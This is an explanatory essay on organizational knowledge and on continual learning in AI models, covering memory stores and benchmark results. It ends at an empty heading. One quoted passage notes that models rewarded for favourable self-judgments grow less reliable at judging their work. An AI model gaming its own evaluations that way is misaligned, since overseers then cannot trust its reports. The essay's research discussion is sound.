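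*Replication as Strategy* (2001), by Winter and Szulanski, presents a theory of business strategy for chains that open many similar outlets, as McDonald's does. Winter and Szulanski argued that such a firm first has to discover, through long and costly experience, which features of a successful outlet are worth copying, although people often think it just exploits a simple formula. A working outlet then serves as a template that newcomers can consult when the written instructions don't cover something. In a later article for managers, they recommended copying the original as closely as possible and adapting the copy only after it works.

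The chip maker Intel took this further with a policy called "Copy Exactly". Making chips involves hundreds of delicate steps, and small differences in equipment or handling can ruin the output for reasons that engineers may take months to identify. Intel therefore told new factories to reproduce every detail of the original site that might affect the process, unless this was physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. Engineers who found an improvement were supposed to introduce it in all the factories.

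This is about as close as a human organization comes to copying a file of weights. Like copying weights, it transfers know-how that nobody can fully explain. But Intel still has to build each factory and train the people in it. It also loses some local improvements, because an engineer has to persuade the whole network of factories before she can use a good idea.

In a franchise, knowledge that isn't part of the original template can stay with the owner whose stores learned it. For *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania that belonged to the same chain but had ten different owners. The cost of making a pizza fell as the stores gained experience. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not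 from that of stores with different owners. The chain had given everyone the same recipes and procedures, so the difference must lie in what people learned afterwards, which owners had little reason to pass on to one another. For the insurer, this suggests that a hundred offices with a common manual won't automatically share what each works out.

### How organizations forget

Organizations also lose know-how, even when nobody deliberately discards it. Researchers call this organizational forgetting or knowledge depreciation, and usually measure it by checking whether recent production improves performance more than older production does.

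Levitt and colleagues did this for the car plant. They replaced the simple count of cars built with a stock of experience that shrinks a little each period: E(t) = δ × [E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)]. Here q is the number of cars built in the previous period and δ is the share of experience the plant retains. They estimated δ at 0.965 from weekly data and 0.985 from daily data. The daily figure works out to about 0.927 over a five-day week, so the plant was losing roughly 3 to 7% of its experience each week. Without new production, only 3 to 20% of the original stock would have remained after a 45-week production year.

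The evidence for those numbers is thin. Adding forgetting to the model hardly improved its fit to the data. Defects were more common on Mondays, as you would expect if people forget things over the weekend, but Levitt and colleagues suspected that Mondays have other problems too.

Aircraft production gives a clearer case. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner whose production rate varied because airlines' orders rose and fell sharply. The labour needed for each plane fell as Lockheed gained experience, but rose again after production slowed. Benkard estimated that the firm lost about 4% of its stock of experience a month, or around 39% a year. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell, and when orders returned it had to rely partly on people who were new to their jobs.

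Not every organization forgets this fast. Egelman and colleagues list several studies that found significant forgetting, including those of the L-1011 and the pizza stores, and others that found little or none. They found none in the component factory they studied themselves. They also point out that a worker who applies habits from one product to another may make more mistakes, which researchers can mistake for forgetting even though she remembers the old job well.

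Levitt and colleagues thought most of the car plant's knowledge was outside the workers, yet they still estimated a high rate of loss. This is somewhat surprising, since knowledge in tools and layouts seems likely to last longer than knowledge in people, who leave. The estimated weekly rate may be too high, or conditions at the plant may have kept changing, so that old fixes stopped being useful. Argote lists the variation in forgetting among the things researchers are still trying to explain.

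*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with people who had worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratories had enormous archives, powerful computer programs and thousands of bombs. But the programs only approximated what happens in an explosion, and designers relied on judgment to decide when to trust the results. They had acquired that judgment over years of working with older designers and comparing their predictions with real tests. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and the experienced designers were getting older.

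MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. People could invent them again, and knowing that it was possible would help them greatly, but they would need more than the documents. As support, MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed to countries that had obtained detailed information about earlier American designs and still needed years of work to build their own. The argument is historical and has not been tested by experiment, and better computers may have replaced some of the judgment that designers needed in 1995. Still, it is a good example of how an organization can keep all its documents and lose much of the ability to use them.

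A trained model doesn't lose skill through disuse, as an organization can. If a firm stores the file of weights for twenty years and then loads it onto suitable chips, the model's skills will be unchanged, though its facts will be twenty years out of date.

### What knowing a workplace is worth

How much a firm gains from copying a model depends partly on how much of a worker's value comes from knowing that particular workplace. Economists have tried to estimate something similar for whole industries.

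Atkeson and Kehoe (2002) studied American manufacturing between 1959 and 1999 in *Measuring Organization Capital*. Payments to workers accounted for 72.9% of output. They calculated that payments for the use of machines and buildings accounted for another 18.4%, which left 8.7% unexplained. They suspected that part of this was the return on what they call organization capital, which is organization-specific knowledge that builds up with experience.

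Atkeson and Kehoe built a mathematical model of manufacturing to find out how large a part. Each new plant in the model starts with the latest blueprint and very little knowledge of how to use it, rather like a new copy of an AI model in an unfamiliar office. Plants then learn at different speeds, and those that learn well hire more workers. Atkeson and Kehoe adjusted the speed of learning until the model matched the growth of real plants. In the American data, plants of the same age together employ about seven times as large a share of the workforce at twenty years old as they did when new. They estimate from this that learning continues for decades, and that organization capital earns about 4% of manufacturing output and is worth about two-thirds as much as all the machines and buildings.

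These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Atkeson and Kehoe assumed that investors earn 5.7% a year on average. At 8%, the unexplained share of output would fall from 8.7% to 5.1%, and at 11.25% it would fall to zero. When they did the same accounting for all nonfinancial corporations, the unexplained share was only 2.7%. They also assumed that plants grow because their productivity rises, but some older plants may have grown because they had more customers or a better reputation. The estimate therefore makes it plausible that local knowledge is worth a great deal, but the exact number is unreliable.

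*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) includes a much smaller comparison, between individual programmers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, timed people on software tasks so that it could measure AI by the length of the tasks it could complete. METR paid outside contractors to work on a handful of issues (bugs to fix and features to add) from its own code, which the code's maintainers had already dealt with. The contractors were competent programmers but had never seen the code, and they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers.

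Both groups could program, so most of the gap presumably came from knowing the code. A maintainer knows which file to open and what else a change will break, while a contractor has to find out by reading the code. If that is right, local knowledge can matter more to a task than quite large differences in general ability. The AI systems that METR tested on these issues performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

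But the comparison covers only a handful of issues at one organization, and only a newcomer's first encounter with the code. The maintainers may also have been better programmers, or have cared more about finishing quickly. By their tenth issue, the contractors would probably have been much faster because they would have remembered what they had learned about the code. A new instance of a model would have to learn it again on the tenth issue, unless somebody had saved what the earlier instances found out.

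## Why a deployed model learns little from its work

Suppose a manager in the river office tells an AI instance that one local builder pads his estimates and that it should take about 15% off them. The instance corrects the claim it is working on and applies the discount to the builder's other claims for the rest of the session. A new session the next morning doesn't have her correction, so it pays his estimates in full.

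This happens because a language model uses its weights to produce text without changing them. The manager's message joins the other text in the context window, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, calculating each token from the weights and the text in the window. To avoid processing all the earlier text again at every step, the software saves intermediate results for each token in the chips' memory. This store, called the KV cache (for "key-value"), is the model's working memory. The manager's message adds to the cache, which changes the answers that follow, but when the session ends, the software can clear the cache to make room for another customer.

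Telling a model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights either, as Transformer's early 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* points out. Claude seems to remember its users only because the software around it saves information in a separate database and retrieves it when needed.

Developers have good reasons to keep the weights frozen. If every comment changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could eventually make it forget its original training. An insurer, for example, would not want claimants to be able to retrain the model that handles their claims. Frozen weights also make testing more meaningful. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after deployment.

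### Whether any public model learns for one customer

As of October 2026, no leading public model appears to change its weights automatically as it works for a particular user or firm. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Cowork and Codex, work agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, carry experience forward through saved memories and written skills. The agent has some choice about what to save, but its weights stay the same. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* calls deployed language models "mostly static artifacts". In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing the context.

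A firm can pay to train a model further. Google's Vertex AI service lets customers train an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen Gemini model. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which is fine for small changes but would be a very awkward way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The insurer could train an adapter on last year's claims, but this is more like sending an employee on a course than like learning on the job, because somebody would have to collect the examples, run the training and check the result.

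Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers as they type, may be the nearest thing to learning on the job. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), it keeps learning from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which edits people will accept. But all those requests train the model on the same objective, and Patel wrote that he had not yet seen models learn different things for different users in this way. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that current systems can't store lasting learning in their weights, but argues that this may be closer than people assume.

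### Teaching the saxophone with notes

Patel had argued in a June 2025 essay that this is a serious limitation (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast, to do jobs like tidying up transcripts and choosing clips to post. Language models ought to be good at these short, text-only tasks, but he rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him more that they didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but he had no comparable way to help a model get better.

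His explanation was that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone without letting any student practise. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for a third student. Patel thought that no child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions, and that users of language models had no other way to teach the models.

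Much of the skill in claims handling is tacit, like that of Polanyi's cyclist, but some of it is easy to record. A handler can write down that a builder pads his estimates, but would find it much harder to write down how to tell over the phone that a claimant is frightened rather than lying.

Patel conceded that models improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the result. It then began to make good suggestions, but it lost its grasp of his style when the session ended. He doubted that summaries would solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarized long sessions, and it sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

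Patel disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher. Bricken had said on Patel's podcast that AI could automate white-collar jobs within five years even if AI progress stopped, because companies could easily collect data on the tasks. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He saw a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person, so that, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

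### Better notes and more investment

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the saxophone example in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. The notes for a model can run to hundreds of thousands of words or more, and the model can look up more as needed. The teacher can also give the student new tools and send the same student back in the same state of mind as often as he likes. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. An employer might not care that this differs from how a child learns.

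He also suggested that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of good examples and start every session with them. Programmers could explain an improvement in a comment next to the code, so that the model reads the reason before it deletes anything. These suggestions seem good, but a person still has to notice what is worth saving and put it into a usable form. A good employee does most of that herself, and Patel's complaint was largely that models don't.

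Mowshowitz's comparison of investments is harder to answer. Firms put enormous effort into their staff, many of whom don't earn back their cost for years. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and years of residency. Hardly anyone had put comparable effort into fitting a model to one job, and it made little sense to try while models were improving so fast. If progress slowed, Mowshowitz expected firms to start making that investment and to copy the results. An insurer that has given a model two afternoons of instruction can't conclude much if it handles claims worse than someone with three years in the office.

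Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes at length, agreed with much of the essay but thought the gap was one of degree. On his account, people at work notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. Reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make successful actions more likely, could work in much the same way. Greenblatt named two things that made it work worse for AI:

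- Models are less reliable at judging whether they have done something well, especially once training rewards them for getting a favourable judgment.
- They learn less from each example, which researchers call lower sample efficiency.

He thought both were improving. He also guessed that ordinary further training would fix Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made it easy to use. He thought something other than learning on the job was holding AI back on most useful tasks. That last point gets weaker as models improve at everything else, because learning on the job then accounts for more of what still holds them back. A difference of degree can also matter a great deal. If a model needs ten thousand examples where a person needs ten, the river office may never see enough floods to teach it.

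Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Patel the following month in the Big Technology Podcast interview *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). He argued that ten million Nobel Prize-winning biologists who couldn't absorb any new information would be handicapped but would still make a lot of breakthroughs. This argument from copying works well for general knowledge, but none of those biologists would ever find out about the builder.

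### Fitting six months into the context window

Amodei also argued that models do learn within the context window, and that nothing in principle prevented a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. If an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep a record of six months of work in its context and learn the job without changing its weights.

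Amodei gave more detail to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that learning in context is like human learning on the job but a little weaker and shorter-term, and that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. By that estimate, six months would take roughly 20 to 100 million tokens. His main evidence came from programming, where he said customers seldom complained that Claude Code didn't know their code or hadn't worked at the company for a year. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code acts as an external memory. Amodei replied that this supported his point, since the model had read in one session what a new employee might take six months to learn.

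A model can pick up whatever a firm has written down by reading it, and software firms write down more than most. But METR found that AI systems from early 2025 performed more like newcomers than maintainers, which suggests that even code leaves out a lot of what maintainers know. Later systems may have narrowed the gap.

Long contexts also take a lot of memory. Patel illustrates this with Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, by comparing how much the computer stores per token of context with how much it stores per token of training data.

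- In training, each weight takes up 16 bits, so the whole model takes up 70 billion × 16 = 1.12 trillion bits. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.12 ÷ 15 comes to about 0.075 bits of weights per token.
- In the context, the KV cache grows by 320 kilobytes with each token. The model has 80 layers, and for each layer the software saves two lists of 1,024 numbers at two bytes a number. That makes 327,680 bytes, or about 2.6 million bits.

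The ratio of 2.6 million to 0.075 is about 35 million. At 2.6 million bits per token, a context of a million tokens fills about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights. Every session on a machine can share one set of weights, but sessions with different histories need separate caches. A hundred offices, each with a million tokens of its own history, would need 33 terabytes in total, and Amodei's 100 million words would take more than 40 terabytes for a single session. Newer designs can store much less per token, and Patel mentions methods that compress the cache or have the model consult only part of it. Amodei called long contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem, which seems fair, but storing them is expensive.

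Patel describes the ratio as a difference in how much information the model stores per token, but the cache does not contain 35 million times as much knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. The other 2.6 million bits are intermediate results, which the computer could work out again from the text and the weights. The training figure is an average, so it depends on how much text was used. If Meta had trained the same model on twice as much text, the figure would have halved and the ratio would have risen to 70 million, although the model would probably have contained more knowledge. The ratio therefore shows that extending the context takes a lot of memory, but it doesn't measure how much a model learns from its context or from training.

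Patel told Amodei that people also find models get worse at using a very long context. Amodei suggested this may happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers customers longer ones. Developers can train on longer contexts, though he said this may be harder.

### Fast learning that fades and slow learning that lasts

Patel's 2026 essay describes a trade-off between learning in context and learning through training. A model can learn something in context from a single mention, but it keeps the lesson only as long as the context lasts. Training stores lessons in the weights, where they stay without taking up more memory, but it usually needs a great many examples. Patel estimates that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as people.

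Training needs so many examples because each one normally changes the weights only slightly. The same weights store the model's other knowledge and abilities, so a change large enough to fix one mistake can damage them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If the insurer trained its model over and over on the manager's one sentence, the model might learn to repeat the sentence without applying it, or to treat all builders as untrustworthy. With thousands of varied examples, training could separate the lesson from her particular wording. But the river office has only one such builder, who may send in six estimates a year.

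Copying eases the dilemma for general skills. A hundred offices produce a hundred times as many examples of an ordinary burglary claim as one office, and Cursor Tab shows that training on data pooled from many users can work. As with the cost of training, sharing does little for local knowledge. Patel writes that the whole point of continual learning is to pick up what is specific to one deployment, such as how the parts of a particular organization fit together, and a training run shared by everyone is badly suited to that.

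Developers can sometimes make up for a shortage of examples by having a model practice. To improve a model at programming, they can set a thousand instances to work on identical copies of the same software and reinforce whatever succeeds. Patel calls such a task "grindable". He thinks AI got better at using websites more slowly than at programming partly because websites are harder to practice on. Amazon, for example, would block a thousand AI agents that kept rehearsing its checkout. A court case or an election is even harder to rehearse. The result may come years later, and nobody can run the same events again with one decision changed to see whether it mattered. The insurer could build a practice version of its claims software, but it couldn't rerun last spring's floods with the real claimants.

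Patel says AI companies are betting that enough practice on millions of artificial tasks will teach models a general ability to learn quickly within a session, even in fields where practice is impossible. He considers it an open question whether this will work. Even if it did, the learning would be lost when the session ended unless someone trained it into the weights. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for customers, and this work currently does almost nothing to improve them. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more case studies in class but has never been allowed to do an internship.

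Patel had become more hopeful since 2025, largely because of self-distillation, which trains a model to give the same answers without a long context that it would give with one. In his sketch of how this might work by the end of 2027, an AI would work with someone for a week, and if the person gave it a thumbs-up, the developer would put what it had learned into the weights. Amodei was already optimistic in 2025, when he told the Big Technology Podcast that reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years before, until developers trained models to write out their steps. He thought there might already be evidence that continual learning was another problem "that is not as difficult as it seems". By February 2026 he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026.

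Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that much harder problems remained. A system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it was solving, and add new knowledge without overwriting the old. Existing methods relied on people to prepare the data.

### The Continual Learning Exam

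Zhao and colleagues tested how well agents carry experience from one assignment to the next. Their exam, published in October 2026, has 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals, from accountants to hardware engineers. Each task has five assignments, called levels, in the same job. The agent must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels draw on what it found out earlier. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chip, diagnoses one of the bugs, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and finally writes a notice to customers who already own the chip.

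The models' weights stayed frozen, so agents could learn only through what their harness kept. A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools, assembles its context and saves its notes. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of harness and model, each on all 120 tasks in the same order. In one trial, an agent had one attempt at each level. In a separate trial, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once.

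| | One attempt | Feedback and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| Levels passed by the best system (Claude Code with Opus 5) | 42.17% | 47.67% |
| Tasks it completed in full, out of 120 | 24 | 28 |

Feedback and a retry raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.33 percentage points across the 17 systems. In that trial, the median system passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks but all five levels in only 8.33%.

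The marking was severe, which may partly explain why these scores look low. A level has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. If an agent met each requirement 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass such a level only about 44% of the time. Fifth levels have nearly twice as many requirements as first levels, and an agent that fails early scores nothing for the levels it never reached. The AI grader also disagreed with human graders on about 3% of individual requirements, or nearly one per level. Without scores for human professionals on the same tasks, it's hard to know how poor a score of 47.67% is.

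The exam also doesn't isolate learning. An agent may fail the fourth level because it forgot something from the second, or because the fourth is simply difficult. The gain between the two trials combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt. Zhao and colleagues say that measuring what agents learned across tasks would require a matching run in which the harness was reset before each task, and they did not include one. Their results therefore show that agents in 2026 often failed to complete a long series of related tasks, but not how much of the failure came from poor learning.

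Zhao and colleagues ran the same six models in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback and a retry, the models passed an average of 28.17% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.75% in OpenClaw. The weights were identical, so the difference must have come largely from the software around them. Hermes-Agent may have produced better notes, but its agents also used nearly twice as many tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

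## Learning through saved notes and written skills

A model with frozen weights can still perform better over time if the software around it keeps notes. The software saves them in a memory store, a collection of records, lessons or written skills that it can later load into the context window. A written skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job.

Suppose the insurer's river office covers the lorries of a haulage company that refuses to pay any invoice for more than one vehicle. The office's AI could learn this rule in five steps:

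1. An instance acts. It sends the company a single invoice for twelve lorries.
2. It receives feedback. The company returns the invoice unpaid, and a clerk at the insurer sends twelve separate ones instead.
3. It writes a lesson. The software shows the instance a record of the job and the clerk's correction, and the instance writes: "When billing this company, send one invoice per vehicle."
4. The software saves the lesson under a title, along with a question that a later instance might ask, such as how this customer wants its invoices.
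5. Another instance retrieves the lesson. A month later it searches the store before billing the company, the software puts the lesson into its context window, and it sends twelve invoices.

If the second instance doesn't search, or its search misses the lesson, it will make the first one's mistake again.

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a real case from an IBM product. An agent filing an expense claim tried to submit a receipt before converting it to a format the system accepted, and had to submit the claim twice. Later, an agent handling another employee's claim retrieved the lesson from the first claim, converted the receipt first and submitted once. This is only one example, but duplicate submissions can be expensive in insurance.

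### Learning on the job at a simulated bank

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this cycle on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. A second AI model played a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent succeeded only if it left the bank's database in exactly the right state. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, but nobody had told it which rules mattered. Even the best models solve only about 40% of the tasks when given the relevant documents.

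The agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next. Without memory, it could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts. With memory, it started with an empty store and wrote lessons after each conversation. In one version, it was told only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do. In another, it also saw the correct sequence of actions once after each failure.

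| Share of attempts that succeeded | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory, told only success or failure | 10.3% | not tested |
| Memory, shown the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Reading the other model's finished store | 28.9% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while Sonnet went from 26 to 48. Mistral solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory. When its only feedback was whether it had succeeded, it solved 5 of them.

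The agent met the same tasks again and copied the correct actions into its notes word for word, so the store may just have held the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved a little differently each time, so the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. The results partly support them. Even in the fourth round, Sonnet failed about half the tasks, so having the answer in the store was often not enough.

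But the agent did no better than usual on its first attempt at a task, even when the store already held lessons from dozens of other tasks. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task depends on its own rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that notes help when a situation recurs, as the haulage company's invoices do every month, but it doesn't show that the agent became better at banking. The three researchers also assumed perfectly reliable feedback and ran each condition only once. They work for the company that makes the memory system.

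### One store for every copy

Both models improved when they read the store the other had built. Mistral did much better with Sonnet's store than with its own, but part of this difference arose because Sonnet's store was complete from the start, while Mistral had to fill its own. In its fourth round with its own store, Mistral succeeded about 24% of the time, compared with 28.9% using Sonnet's. Sonnet also benefited from rules written by a much weaker model, which had solved some tasks that Sonnet hadn't.

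This is possible because the store is text. Once the river office saves the rule about invoices, instances in all hundred offices can search for it, and office 101 will have it from its first day. When the insurer switches to a new model, it can keep the store, whereas an adapter trained for the old model generally won't work with the new one. A human firm also keeps its manuals when people leave, but each new employee has to find time to read them.

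Notes also make it practical to save local knowledge. Writing down a fact about one river town takes so little effort that it can be worthwhile even for a single copy of the model, whereas training the fact into the weights would take too much.

But a store of notes that suits one model may not suit another. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model did worse with another model's memory than with none. Jayaram and colleagues found that models also differ in how many notes they can use. They had agents write notes on what they learned from their own work in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without notes and 89.3% with all 191 of its notes. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, went from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its own, but reached 55.4% when the software selected about 29 for each task.

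Condensing the notes can remove most of their value. When Jayaram and colleagues asked for a short list of the most relevant rules, they got twelve that read well but raised DeepSeek's score by only 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the full set of 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from a single lesson each. Hayek similarly worried that statistics sent to a central planner would leave out important details.

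### When a good lesson harms other work

Keeping many lessons makes it more important to decide where each one applies. The river office may learn to wait for a surveyor before authorizing repairs to a flooded cellar, but the same wait could be harmful when a pipe has burst.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* with a model that repaired short computer programs. The programs fell into nine families, each with its own kind of repair. Over twelve rounds, the model tried some repairs, proposed a new written skill of up to 360 characters, and kept the skill only if it passed tests on the current family and didn't harm performance on families the model had already seen.

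In each of eight runs, the first skill the model kept was about boundaries, for example whether to count a value that falls exactly on a limit. This skill raised the score on boundary problems by 0.398 but lowered it on four other families of problems, in one case by 0.461. The tests didn't detect the harm because the first round had no earlier families to check. Using the skill on every problem gave an average score of 0.713, below the 0.775 the model scored when it learned nothing. Using it only on boundary problems gave 0.816.

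Cheng and colleagues then ran 27 longer sequences in which the model could build up several skills. Keeping a separate skill for each family scored 0.848, against 0.785 with one skill for everything and 0.793 with no learning. None of the 63 skills the model saved lowered the next score. But the software had labels for the families, which an insurer's claims lack. When the software had to work out the family itself, the score fell to 0.810. Deliberately retrieving a skill from the wrong family scored lower than using only the general instructions.

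A second, stronger model showed no clear gain from any of this, perhaps because it already scored 0.909 without learning. Compared with strict testing, a looser test let through more useful updates and so raised the average score to 0.884, but it also let through 11 harmful updates out of 287. An insurer might accept that trade-off for the wording of letters but not for decisions about whether to pay.

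### Documentation instead of weight updates

The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts, good summaries and thorough documentation could provide most of what people want from learning on the job. After each task, the model would write short memories, such as a company's preference for German, which would always be in its context window. It would also save detailed documentation of what it did and learned to disk, where it could look it up later.

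The essay roughly estimates how long a model could save memories before running out of space. If a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task, 500,000 are left for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of memories per task, the model would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model, which could inherit the notes, compress them and carry on. The 1,000-token figure is deliberately high, since many memories could point to a document. If the model saved only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last more than a year.

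According to the essay, this doesn't yet work very well because writing such notes is hard. A model has to work out what it knows that a fresh instance wouldn't, and guess how that instance will interpret the note. The essay proposes training models by rewarding them for how well later instances perform with their notes, with a penalty for length. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated, so that models also learn when to ignore a note. The author had not tested this, but *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training a model to use retrieved experience substantially improved its performance on unfamiliar groups of tasks.

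The essay also questions the comparison with human memory. People can keep only about ten things in mind at once, so they depend on long-term memory for anything complicated. A model that can read a shelf of documents in seconds may need it much less. This is a fair reply to Patel's saxophone example, in which students had to learn from written instructions at human speed.

### What people can't write down

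A commenter on the essay objected that some tacit skills can't usefully be written as notes. Language models can pick up the rules of chess from text in their context, but they can't learn to play like the best humans from the amount of material a person would need. Looking things up uses the skills a model already has, and the commenter thought real continual learning would give it new ones. The essay's author replied that Claude can learn an invented game from its rules and some examples, and that if it wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them, a fresh instance with those notes should play better. That seems right for an average player, but it doesn't show how much such a player could improve with notes.

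In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare a memory store to a diary, which helps only when its owner thinks to consult it. They also state the objection mathematically. Suppose each task combines two of *k* basic elements, giving *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs. A model with a store gets every stored pair right, but at most a fraction *a* of the others. If the store covers a fraction *s* of all pairs, the model's accuracy is at most *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*. The store must therefore cover at least (*t* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the pairs for the model to reach an accuracy of *t*.

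With 100 policy clauses, for example, there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the unfamiliar pairs right and the insurer wants 90% accuracy, the store needs 3,960 worked examples. A model that learned the underlying rule in its weights might need far fewer, if the rule were simple. But if the frozen model could work out the rule from a few examples in its context, its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs would rise and the disadvantage would disappear, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine how much notes can do unless we measure that accuracy for real jobs.

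The objection is weaker for claims handling, for two reasons. First, Polanyi's point that a lesson depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort also applies to notes. A model can use a note that one garage sends old photographs because its weights already give it the skill to judge photographs, so the note only has to supply the local fact. Second, a store can also hold complete records of past work, which may show how to do something that nobody can explain. Know-how that is both tacit and local, like the claims handler's ear for one garage's calls, is the hardest case. Recordings of the calls might be enough to teach it, but a written rule probably wouldn't be.

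### Comparing notes with weight updates

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same 109 tasks. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through related tasks in four settings, including fixing one software project and correcting queries to one financial database. Unlike the banking agent, it was scored only on tasks it had not yet practised, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks in the same setting.

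Without learning, the model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks. Keeping records of its past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, a larger gain than any weight update alone produced. Combining those records with reinforcement learning gave 51.6%. With only the records, the model spent less time looking things up, but it often skipped checks that the current task needed. An experienced claims handler can also skip needed checks when a new claim looks like one she has seen before. Adding reinforcement learning restored some of the model's checks.

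Other comparisons also favour text over changes to a model's weights. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports a success rate of 76.4% on 749 software tasks with past experience in the model's context, 51.4% after distilling that experience into the weights, and 8.0% after ordinary training on the same records. On a second set of six tasks, distillation kept nearly all the benefit. In *GEPA* (2025), software that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions beat reinforcement learning by an average of 6% across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

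Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, found the opposite. They gave small models long series of office and AI research tasks, with feedback on one attempt at each. Their method of updating the weights improved performance more than retrieving successful past cases or writing down skills did. CLaaS, a system that updates a deployed agent's weights, also beat in-context learning in an instruction-following test.

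Tan's team also used Qwen3.5-9B, so model size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The amount of experience may explain some of it. Mirtaheri and colleagues had between 21 and 44 tasks in each setting, while Tan and colleagues had about 2,000, and training usually needs many examples. The winning method also let the model practise each task again in a saved copy of the workspace and grade its own attempts, so it had more to learn from. If this explanation is right, the insurer might do best to train on its thousands of burglary claims and keep a note about the haulage company.

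It is also unclear which kind of note works best. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) found that keeping recent history in the context was a strong method. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), this method beat several purpose-built memory systems. Claude Code was an exception, with the second-highest gain in the benchmark.

### How memory stores go wrong

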